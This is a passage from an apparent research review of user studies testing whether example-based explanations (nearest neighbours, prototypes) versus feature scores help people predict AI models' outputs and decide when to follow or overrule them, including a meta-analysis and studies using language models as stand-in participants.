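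Equal information is the hardest condition to meet with examples. A loan officer who sees two past borrowers with known repayment records learns about lending as well as about the model, so a group shown such examples may do better because it has more data. A fair control group would see as many labelled cases, chosen without regard to the current applicant. Hase and Bansal met this condition by showing the same cases in both rounds and adding only the explanations. But their participants studied those cases twice, so practice might account for part of any gain. Adding another group that studied them twice without explanations would rule this out.

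### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people what they think of an explanation is far easier than testing whether it helps them predict or correct a model's behavior. Jeyakumar and colleagues collected 4,970 responses from 455 people, who saw an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and picked the better explanation. When nearest neighbours were one of the options, people chose them in 89.6% of comparisons for images, 84.8% for heartbeat recordings and 70.9% for spoken words. But for tweets, they chose nearest neighbours in only 43.7% of the comparisons that included them, and LIME's highlighted words in 70.4% of the comparisons that included those.

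The heartbeat result is a reason for caution. The researchers doubted that laypeople could tell whether the model had classified a heartbeat correctly, so they supplied the true label in the questions that checked participants' attention. Yet participants who judged heartbeats preferred examples almost as strongly as those who judged photographs. They may have liked seeing two similar wave patterns side by side, but that would hardly prepare them to overrule the model.

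*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested examples on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a neural network tries to recognise it. Normative explanations showed training drawings of the intended object, while comparative explanations showed similar drawings of other things. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users with normative explanations felt they understood the system better and thought it was more capable. Comparative explanations did not always improve users' opinion of the system, possibly because they sometimes revealed its limitations. An overseer needs to know those limitations, so a developer who chose the type of explanation that made users think better of the system could easily choose the wrong one.

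Buçinca and colleagues directly compared people's opinions with their performance. Their simulated AI was right about 75% of the plates of food, and its explanations were either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. One group of 183 people predicted the AI's decisions, which is a proxy task (an artificial task that stands in for the real one). They did equally well with both kinds of explanation (64% correct), and 62% preferred the AI that gave examples.

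Other participants judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's help. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted the AI more with them. But when the AI was wrong, they got 63% of answers right with examples and 48% with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, the difference was not significant. So neither the proxy task nor participants' preferences revealed the advantage of examples. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

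They suspect the reason is mental effort, because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision but can skip it when making their own. In a smaller study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred examples, as in the proxy task. Speaking may have made them pay more attention. It is less certain that the advantage on errors would be as large elsewhere, because the researchers supplied the examples themselves. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries, the pictures revealed the confusion. A real retrieval method may select past cases that are less revealing.

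Other results also suggest that ratings are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher-rated explanations led to better predictions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice (a correlation of 0.425). Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the advice they followed was right.

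### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models as participants. In November 2026, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley ran adaptations of five published studies on 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. The correlation between each model's ranking of the explanations and the human ranking averaged 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. It was highest for how much an explanation made people want to see a recommended film (0.76), and lowest for how willing loan applicants were to make changes that would get them accepted (0.51).

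The adaptation closest to an overseer's work came from Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which people predicted incomes from census records. The human participants were most accurate with nearest neighbours, less accurate with no AI, and least accurate with feature scores. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with this order, and four matched it exactly. A random ranking of three conditions would correlate positively half the time and match exactly one time in six, so these results are less impressive than they sound. The no-AI control condition also lacked both the AI's prediction and the explanation, so comparisons with it mix the effects of the two.

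A second task from the same experiment, identifying people's professions from short biographies, did not work well because the language models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their answers only slightly.

The models were also poor substitutes for 70 healthcare professionals who had used explanations to improve a classifier by editing its training data. Of the 14 correlations, 12 were positive, but only five were clearly above zero, and two Claude models had correlations of −0.5. In a sample of 420 responses, 21% contradicted the numbers or rules the model was given. Of the 40 responses that achieved a new best accuracy, 19 did so by getting only one more of the 116 test cases right.

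Stand-ins tended to agree better with people where the differences in the human results were large, so they are most dependable where a fairly small human study would have been enough. Kenny and colleagues recommend using them to decide which explanations to test on people, not to replace the test.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that a language model can correctly predict another model's outputs without using the explanation, in which case its success is no evidence that the explanation would help a person. The reliance rankings that Kenny and colleagues compared were based on overall accuracy, so a language model standing in for people could reproduce them perfectly and still miss a rise in RAIR that a fall in RSR cancels out.

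## Predicting what the model will output

Two experiments directly tested whether examples help people predict a model's outputs. In both, people who saw examples did better on some measures, but the gains were modest and could have had other causes.

### Prototypes and four other explanations

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and analysed 2,166 of their predictions. The students tried to predict two kinds of classifier. One sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, and the other used census records to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five explanations:

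- LIME gave weights for five words or facts.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same output very likely.
- Decision Boundary listed small edits to the input that would eventually flip the output.
- Prototype showed the learned prototype closest to the input, with scores for up to six features.
- Composite combined the other four.

The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the explanations. It divides the same predictions in two ways, first by type of test and then by type of data. Bold marks statistically significant results.

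| Explanation | New inputs | Altered inputs | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | +1.0 | **+11.3** |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Decision Boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | **+9.5** | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Prototypes helped students predict how the output would respond to a change in the input (p = .032, 95% confidence interval about 1 to 18 points), but not what the output would be for a new input. LIME helped with census records (p = .014). Neither result is secure, because about one in 20 comparisons would reach significance by chance even if no explanation had any effect. With the 20 comparisons made here, neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

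A plausible reason why prototypes would help only with altered inputs is that students could see the explanation of the original input while making their predictions. One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the classifier had called it positive. The altered version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The prototype was another backhanded compliment, about a film that "isn't a great movie", and the feature scores highlighted "but" and "funny", both of which remained in the altered version. Five of six answers from students with prototypes or LIME correctly predicted that the output would stay positive, up from three without explanations.

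For new inputs, students had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained cases, and some found this difficult. They had also seen only part of the model, because the prototype network for reviews had 40 prototypes for each class and they could have seen at most a fifth of all the prototypes in 16 explanations.

Readers also may not be able to tell which similarity between a prototype and the input matters. When the classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, the closest prototype was a review that praised a first-time director, and no feature score was large enough to display. The classifier labeled an altered version of the sentence negative, but only 7 of 13 predictions across all the methods were correct.

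Even if the gain is real, the examples may not have caused it. Students in the prototype group were predicting a different network from the students who saw LIME, and the prototype network may have been easier to predict. The prototype group also saw feature scores next to each prototype. A cleaner test would use the prototype network for everyone and show one group only the prototypes and another only the scores.

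The students gave prototypes the lowest average rating of the five explanation methods on census records, 4.2 out of 7, but ratings were not clearly linked to accuracy in this experiment.

### Similar images next to the input

In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested examples without feature scores. They asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label each of 60 photographs as related to baseball. The photographs came in three blocks of 20, and people learned the classifier's answer after each one. In the last two blocks, one group also saw the four images most similar to each photograph.

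In the final block, people shown the similar images predicted 14.3 of the 20 outputs correctly, compared with 12.8 for people not shown them. The classifier was right about 14 photographs in every block, and people without the similar images recognised about 98% of the photographs correctly, so they could have scored nearly 14 by assuming that the classifier would always be right. They scored lower because they predicted errors on the wrong photographs. The similar images raised people's scores to about the level of this simple strategy, which would not have caught any errors.

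People did better when more of the four images belonged to the class that the classifier chose, which suggests that they often chose the majority class. This rule is sensible if the classifier tends to treat similar images alike, but it can mislead when the network represents images similarly and the classifier still assigns them to different classes.

People in that group also became less accurate in their own identifications of the photographs once the similar images appeared. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two blocks, while the other group stayed at about 98%. An overseer needs independent judgement to overrule a model, so an explanation that improves predictions of the model while weakening that judgement could do harm overall.

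The choice of images also did not depend on what the classifier had learned about baseball. A general-purpose network turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a separate model learned to sort these lists into baseball and other subjects. Glasgow and colleagues used the lists to find similar images but did not adjust the general-purpose network for baseball, so the same four images would have appeared even if the sorting model had learned something quite different, for instance from mislabelled photographs.

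### Maps of the important parts of an image

For images, a feature-based explanation is usually a map highlighting the regions that mattered most to the output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to test six kinds of map. They assigned each person to a single condition to avoid the practice effects possible in Hase and Bansal's design. To check whether any map at all would make people try harder, they showed one group maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture, without reference to the model.

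People studied 15 images in three sets of five. After each set, they predicted the model's outputs for seven new images shown without maps. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests for some conditions.

| | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
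| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |

The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM maps highlighted the background, and people who noticed this could predict the classifier's output on new pictures. The maps also helped people predict the output of a leaf classifier, even though they could not classify the leaves themselves. None of the six methods helped with the fox classifier. The researchers had chosen the fox images so that the classifier got about half of them wrong.

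Colin and colleagues think this is because maps show where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader still doesn't know which ear shape leads to which output. In their data, maps became less useful as the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Examples might help by showing several ears that the model treats alike side by side, but the experiment did not include them.

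Scores on the usual automated tests of faithfulness did not predict which maps would help. The maps that scored best were among the least useful for the huskies and leaves. A developer who chose explanations by these scores alone could therefore pick ones that people learn little from.

### Different readings of the same map

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to find out how much a map could help under ideal conditions. They created "oracle" maps that followed simple rules and gave far more information than a real method's maps would. They tested these and two real methods on 43 people with some machine learning experience, split into seven groups.

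In one task, people had to choose which of two models was more likely to be right about whether a picture contained a bus or train. One model had learned from mislabelled pictures and actually detected cars. Comparing the two oracle maps always indicated the right choice, but people who had the maps throughout got 75.6% of the answers right, which was not significantly better than the 67.8% for people with no maps.

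People who saw the oracle maps disagreed about what they meant. One thought the better model looked for "long horizontal smears". Another thought the worse model used things with "smooth lines", and a third thought it focused on tracks, buildings or people. About 42% mentioned its mistakes with cars, compared with 17% of people who had no maps. But being able to describe the fault did not make them significantly better at choosing between the models on individual pictures.

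In a second task, people predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's output. Blurring never changed the output if the model had found no bus or train in the original. Of the people without maps, 83% mentioned this pattern, compared with 33% of those with oracle maps and 13% of those with maps from the real methods. The maps seem to have drawn attention to details of single pictures rather than to the outputs. With about six people in each group, Im and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so the varied readings are better evidence than the lack of a significant gain.

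Some participants used pictures they had already seen as examples. When the maps were available only during training, 39% of people described matching a new picture to similar earlier ones, compared with 6% when the maps stayed on screen.

### Predicting an error instead of an output

An overseer who knows the right answer can predict an error by predicting the model's output. For example, anyone who can see that a photograph shows a football match knows that "baseball" would be an error. This does not work for loan decisions, because no one yet knows whether the borrower will repay. An overseer can also predict an error without predicting the output. A manager may know that a model is unreliable on a certain subject without knowing which wrong answer it will give, and that is enough to decide which cases to keep away from the model.

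In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used examples to directly teach people when to rely on a classifier. They assume that people facing a new case recall similar ones and do what worked then, or fall back on habit if no similar case comes to mind. The teaching cases should therefore cover the areas where habit leads to the most mistakes.

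Their algorithm needs labelled cases from outside the model's training data, and estimates of how often the person and the model are wrong about each. It first records whether the person should answer each case alone or defer to the model. It then builds up the set D of teaching cases by repeatedly adding the pair that solves

(z, γ) = arg min L(D ∪ {(z, γ)})

Here z is a possible teaching case, γ sets how similar another case must be for the same lesson to apply, and L is the total loss, such as the number of mistakes, if the person applies every lesson as intended. Suppose a loan officer always follows the network, which is likely to misjudge 20 of 40 applicants with short credit histories. The officer would misjudge 10 of them without it. A teaching case that persuaded the officer to decide all 40 alone would therefore prevent about 10 mistakes, and the algorithm would choose it unless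 another case prevented more.

Picking the best case at each step does not always produce the best set, but Mozannar and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse it can be:

L(Dₘ) ≤ (1 − 1/e) L(D*) + (1/e) L(∅)

Dₘ is the set the algorithm chooses, D* is the best possible set and ∅ means no teaching. Since e is about 2.718, the chosen set achieves at least 63% of the possible improvement. If the officer would make 30 mistakes without teaching and 10 with the best set, the algorithm's set would leave at most 17. The proof assumes that the same action is best for every case a lesson covers, and it applies only to people who learn exactly as it assumes.

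During the teaching, the person answered a question, then saw the right answer, the AI's answer and advice on whether to defer to the AI. They then saw two more cases, one just inside the area where the lesson applied and one just outside it. Finally, they wrote the lesson down as a rule.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 150 online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. One group learned from nine cases chosen by the algorithm, and another from cases chosen using LIME. In the test, both groups could press a button to let the AI answer, but could not see its answer first. A third group had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding. Scores out of 100 measure how closely an answer's words matched those of the correct answer.

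| | Algorithm's cases | LIME's cases | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

The people taught with the algorithm's cases became better at choosing which questions to answer themselves, but showed little sign of knowing when to defer to the AI. The AI was right about 7 of the 15 test questions, so deferring at random would have scored 46.7%, within the margin of error of their 50.7%. The untaught group was better at deferring, but its members could check the AI's answer against the passage. The experiment had no group with neither the teaching nor the AI's answers, so we can't tell how much the teaching added.

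Only 25 of the 50 people taught with the algorithm's cases wrote accurate lessons, compared with 14 of the 50 taught with LIME's. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at questions about musicians. In the algorithm's group, people who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall and the rest scored 53.5, although careful workers might have done better on both the lessons and the test anyway. Even people who wrote accurate lessons often failed to follow them.

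The AI was also unusually easy to learn about, because it was a simulation that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Mozannar and colleagues had examined a leading real model for the task, but found only a few small areas where its errors clustered. An overseer of that model would have had to learn narrower lessons and would have gained less from them.

### Predicting language models

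In a 2023 follow-up, Mozannar and others taught people written descriptions of where a model tends to fail. People were then more accurate when working with an image model, but not when answering exam questions with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may correctly expect the model to fail and still not know the answer.

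Stringham and colleagues reused the descriptions to teach 20 people, mainly doctoral students and their friends, when to use the model. Participants decided whether they would use it for each of 20 questions, before and after the teaching, and 18 of them judged better the second time. No comparison group answered twice without teaching, so part of the gain may come from having more time to think. On questions about moral scenarios, the accuracy of people's judgements fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not fit. The researchers also found that the follow-up's automatic method described the model's known weaknesses only moderately well, so some of what people learned may have been wrong.

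Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, came closer to using examples. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. They were more likely to revise it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

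When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Llama-2, an open model from 2023, correctly tracked one player through a series of position swaps in a football team, but failed an almost identical question. Vafa and colleagues used the judgements to predict what people would expect of eight models. If users needed to be 99% confident before relying on a model, GPT-4 matched their expectations worst, although it was the most capable of the eight. All eight models are now old, so their particular failures matter less than the general risk that one good answer makes people too confident about the next.

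*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested whether a model's explanations of its own reasoning help people predict its answers. For example, people saw GPT-4's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predicted its answer to a variant about a sports car. They predicted more accurately when they could also read GPT-4's explanation. Explanations also improved language models' accuracy on the same task, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which was already more accurate without them.

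Explanations are less dependable when the answer is longer than yes or no. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, checked whether GPT-4 Turbo's explanation of one output held for similar requests. For news summaries, 81% to 89% of what the explanation led a reader to expect appeared in the new output, compared with 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. People judged the outputs after seeing them, so the study measured whether the explanations supported accurate predictions but did not test whether people could make them.

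*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behavior and mistakes, which matter more to an overseer than routine answers. Five language models, standing in for people, predicted how a model's behavior would change when the prompt changed. The model's ordinary explanations did not help them. After the researchers trained the model to explain itself better, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

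None of these studies of language models showed people training examples. Such examples may not help much, since Anthropic found that any single passage contributes very little to a typical output. A handful of passages might still reveal a broad pattern, for example that the model learned medical advice mostly from advertisements. To test this, researchers could give one group the most influential passages and another group passages on the same subject chosen without using the model, then ask both groups to predict the model's answers to new questions.

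## Following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong

A loan officer who correctly predicts that the network will output "Bad" still has to decide whether to refuse the loan. Researchers have tested whether examples improve such decisions, with conflicting results. The most encouraging results come from 26 people who thought aloud as they worked, while larger experiments found less benefit or none.

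### Two neighbours with their true labels

Chen and colleagues split the 26 people between two tasks. Half used census facts, such as age, occupation and working hours, to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read online biographies and chose between five professions: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again in a new order with a model's help. The model's prediction came with LIME's feature scores for eight cases and with the two nearest neighbours from the training data for the other eight. Each neighbour was shown with the model's prediction for it and its ground-truth label.

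In ordinary tests, the models were right about 81% of incomes and 75% of biographies. Chen and colleagues deliberately included more errors, so the model was right about only 10 of each person's 16 cases (62.5%). The table shows how often the final answers were right.

| | Incomes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Person with model and feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
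| Person with model and two neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People shown neighbours were more accurate than either people or the model alone, which is called complementary performance. They could not have achieved this by copying the nearest neighbour's label, which would have been right only 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for biographies. The improvement over people working alone was significant for biographies (p = .04) but not quite for incomes (p = .07). Feature scores did not significantly change overall accuracy on either task.

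The next table divides the same decisions by whether the person's first answer and the model's prediction were right. Each percentage is the share of final answers that were right.

| First answer | Model | Incomes, feature scores | Incomes, neighbours | Biographies, feature scores | Biographies, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 71% | 67% | 72% | 58% |
| Right | Wrong | 43% | 50% | 41% | 75% |
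| Right | Right | 92% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4% | 29% | 9% | 21% |

The top row is RAIR and the second is RSR, except that people gave their first answers in a separate round instead of just before seeing the advice. For biographies, people with neighbours followed the model less often when it was right than people with feature scores did, but kept their own right answers far more often when it was wrong. The two ratios add up to 1.33 with neighbours and 1.13 with feature scores, so people with neighbours were better at telling good advice from bad.

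For incomes, the sum of the ratios hardly differed (1.17 and 1.14). Out of 104 answers in each condition, people got 11 more right with neighbours than with feature scores. Eight of those 11 came from cases that the ratios leave out, where the person's first answer had matched the model's, and in five of those eight both had been wrong. Overseers rarely catch such errors, because they have to doubt their own judgement as well as the model's.

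The neighbours seem to have helped mainly by showing people the model's mistakes on similar cases. Across both tasks, people with neighbours made 78 decisions in which the model was wrong. In 23 of these, the model had also been wrong about both neighbours, and people gave the right answer in 20. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times (25%), not much better than the 21% they managed on wrong predictions with feature scores. This warning gave no false alarms, since the model had never been wrong about both neighbours in the 130 decisions where it was right. The IBM tutorial does not show whether past applicants repaid, so its officer could not get this warning.

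Complementary performance was easier to reach because the model was wrong so often. If the models had their ordinary accuracy and people kept the same success rates on right and wrong predictions, people shown neighbours would get about 81% of incomes and 76% of biographies right. The models alone would get about 81% and 75%. People shown feature scores would get 73% on both tasks. Neighbours would still be the better explanation, but even with them, adding a person would barely improve accuracy. This fits the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations rarely enable complementary performance.

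### What led people to overrule the model

Chen and colleagues used what participants said aloud to identify three kinds of intuition behind decisions to overrule the model. One was a strong sense of the right answer, as when a participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot ignored the model's prediction about one. People could form their own judgement before seeing the neighbours because they could read the case first. LIME's coloured highlights were on the biography itself, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". People who had a weak sense of the answer and could find nothing wrong with the explanation tended to defer to the model.

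People also used their intuition about features, meaning their beliefs about which facts matter and how much. When shown feature scores, some rejected a correct prediction they had originally agreed with because they thought a particular weight was too high or too low. When shown neighbours, they considered whether the past cases were really similar and what the differences implied, and they sometimes learned something new about the task. One person correctly rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did the two neighbouring biographies, both of professors.

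The remaining kind of intuition was about the model's limitations. Most people noticed when the model had been wrong about the neighbours. The nearest equivalent with feature scores is a set of weights that point about equally in both directions. Few people noticed this, and noticing it was not strongly related to deciding correctly. These accounts come from people's own commentary, so they cannot show how much each kind of intuition contributed.

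Noticing the model's mistakes takes little knowledge of the subject, so Chen and colleagues expected neighbours to be especially useful to people who know little. The five people with the lowest first-round scores improved from 43.8% to 52.5%, but people selected for a bad first round usually do better in the next one by chance alone.

The participants were also better prepared than most people to understand the warning. Chen and colleagues chose them from 237 volunteers recruited through Twitter and a technology company's message boards. About 73% had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. A loan officer, unlike someone who has trained models, might need to be told what it means when a model gets two similar cases wrong. Thinking aloud probably also made people study the neighbours more carefully, whereas on a busy day at a bank they might skip them.

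Nobody saw the prediction without an explanation, so some of the gain over working alone may have come from the prediction itself. The comparison with feature scores avoids this problem, but it is based on few decisions. The 75% RSR for biographies, for example, comes from only 20. Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory and ask readers to focus on the trends instead of the p-values.

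Participants in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who judged the fat content of meals, also caught more of the AI's errors with examples than with ingredient lists. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Kim and others in which people accepted fewer wrong predictions with prototypes than with feature-based explanations.

### Larger experiments with weaker results

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested far more people. They asked 782 participants whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. Each person judged 32 cases, answering before and after seeing the model's prediction. The prediction came with one of four explanations or with none:

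- feature importance, which showed how much the model relied on each fact
- feature contribution, which showed how each fact affected the prediction for this case
- nearest neighbours
- counterfactuals

Wang and Yin judged explanations by whether people understood the model better, recognised when it was uncertain, and trusted it to the right degree. According to Chen and colleagues, examples did worse than feature-based explanations at encouraging appropriate reliance. Wang and Yin used only examples that the model classified correctly, one from the predicted class and one from the other, so their examples could never reveal an error.

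The extended study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), reported three experiments with simpler and more complex models. On tasks that people felt they knew something about, feature contribution met more of the three aims than the other explanations, even when the model was complex. On unfamiliar tasks, many of the explanations met none of the aims. Loan officers are familiar with their work, so this evidence favours feature contribution for them. However, people who feel they know something about crime may not use explanations the way a trained professional would.

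Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, came closest to the bank's situation. They asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications described by 11 facts, such as the applicant's income. Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without feedback, earning a 12 pence bonus for each right answer. The model was 83% accurate in ordinary tests, but was right about only five of the eight applications in each set.

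Cau and Spano divided people between six conditions. One group had no AI, and another saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. The other four saw the same information plus one type of explanation: the three nearest neighbours, feature contributions, a rule or three counterfactuals. This design compares advice with neighbours to advice alone, which Chen and colleagues' experiment did not. For each neighbour, the screen showed the model's prediction but not the ground-truth label.

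Cau and Spano found that examples had "no measurable impact" on accuracy, on how often people agreed with the model, or on how hard they found the task. Feature contributions (p = .035) and counterfactuals (p = .015) came closer to significantly improving accuracy, but neither met the stricter threshold of .01 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They also found no significant differences between any two conditions.

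Cau and Spano seem to have presented the examples with reasonable care. They highlighted the differences between the neighbours and the present case, as some of Chen and colleagues' participants had suggested. Eleven people praised the examples as a quick and easy way to compare applications, but another eleven said the examples lacked detail or were hard to trust.

The model's confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds that people would agree with the model were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low. But the model was wrong about two of the four applications on which it was confident, and only one of the four on which it was not. An officer who sees a confidence figure next to three past cases may pay more attention to the figure, whatever the cases show.

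Cau and Spano's study had about 48 people and 384 decisions in each condition, so it could easily have missed a gain of five percentage points. Participants also saw the advice before giving their own answer, so the experiment could not measure RAIR or RSR. An earlier study of stock trading by Cau and others found that when the model was confident but wrong, people followed it more often with examples than with feature-based or rule-based explanations.

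### Other explanations also add little

Feature-based explanations often do not help people catch a model's errors, which makes examples harder to dismiss. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020), Carton, Mei and Resnick asked people to judge whether others would consider social media posts toxic, with advice from an unreliable model. Explanations of the model's reasons did not help people detect its mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that when the model was wrong, people with feature scores gave fewer right answers than they had given alone, and the drop was significant for biographies.

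*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports that explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve people's accuracy or their ability to trust the model at the right times. If anything, accuracy was slightly lower with explanations. The paper also reinterprets Lai and Tan's finding that explanations improved people's decisions. Those explanations had made people more willing to accept the model's predictions, whether right or wrong. Because the model was much more accurate than the people, almost anything that made them defer to it would have improved their decisions.

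In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), people made decisions without AI, with a prediction alone, or with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to improve their accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. People could sometimes tell right predictions from wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change this ability. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of how well people did. This suggests that a bank may improve its officers' decisions more by spending on a better model than by spending on explanations.

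The evidence on counterfactuals is mixed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared explanation types on 286 people and reported benefits from counterfactuals and shortcomings in confidence scores. In Cau and Spano's experiment, counterfactuals made people more likely to agree with the model when it was right, although they found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature contributions.

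### Pooled results from 33 studies

A single experiment may be too small to detect a modest benefit, so Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how often people chose the right answer. To put different tasks on one scale, Haag calculated Hedges' g for each comparison:

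g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the average accuracy of people with explanations, and M₀ is the average accuracy of the comparison group. The standard deviation, s, measures how much accuracy varies between people within the groups. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for overestimation in small samples.

People with AI advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of this gain came from the advice, since explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations over advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If the standard deviation were 15 percentage points, explanations would add about 1.4 points, or one or two more right decisions in every hundred.

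Haag then separated the explanations by type:

| Explanation | Gain over AI advice alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attribution had an effect clearly different from zero, but this does not show that it works better than examples, because the differences between the three types of explanation could easily be due to chance (p = .49). The estimate for examples is less precise, and its interval runs from a small loss to a gain larger than the estimate for feature attribution. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that interval would run from about two points lower to four points higher.

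Even the overall gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where the gain was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval that just included zero.

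The results also varied more than chance would explain. Much of this variation came from five unusual comparisons. Without them, the average hardly changed (0.10) and the remaining results were fairly consistent. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same type could help in one setting but not another. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure how well each explanation suited its task.

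Haag's rules for choosing studies exclude experiments in which each person worked under several conditions, because what people learn in one condition can affect the next. Chen and colleagues' experiment had this design, so the average omits the most favourable evidence for neighbours with true labels. Haag also left out 15 articles in which people predicted the model's output instead of making the decision themselves, so the pooled figures do not measure simulatability. The rules also exclude studies that gave explanations only before or after the task, including those that tried to teach people about a model in advance. The average covers only accuracy, so it can hide changes in reliance.

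## Why people accept errors that come with good examples

People who see examples can become better at guessing a model's output and also more willing to accept it when it is wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell found signs of both effects in the same 274 people, mostly psychology students and online workers.

### Two pictures of the wrong bird

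Participants named the bird species in 12 photographs, before and after seeing a model's suggestion, using a reference picture of each species. The model was right about seven of the 12. One group saw only the model's suggestions, and the other three also saw explanations. The second group saw maps from SHAP, a feature-based method that scores how much each pixel contributed. The third saw the two nearest neighbours that ExMatchina found in the training data, and the fourth saw those neighbours with SHAP maps applied to them. The researchers left the neighbours unlabelled so that the examples would contain no more information than the maps.

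The table shows the averages for each group, including how often people accepted good corrections (RAIR) and kept right answers against bad advice (RSR).

| | Suggestion only | Maps | Neighbours | Neighbours and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Final answers right | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| RAIR | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| RSR | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

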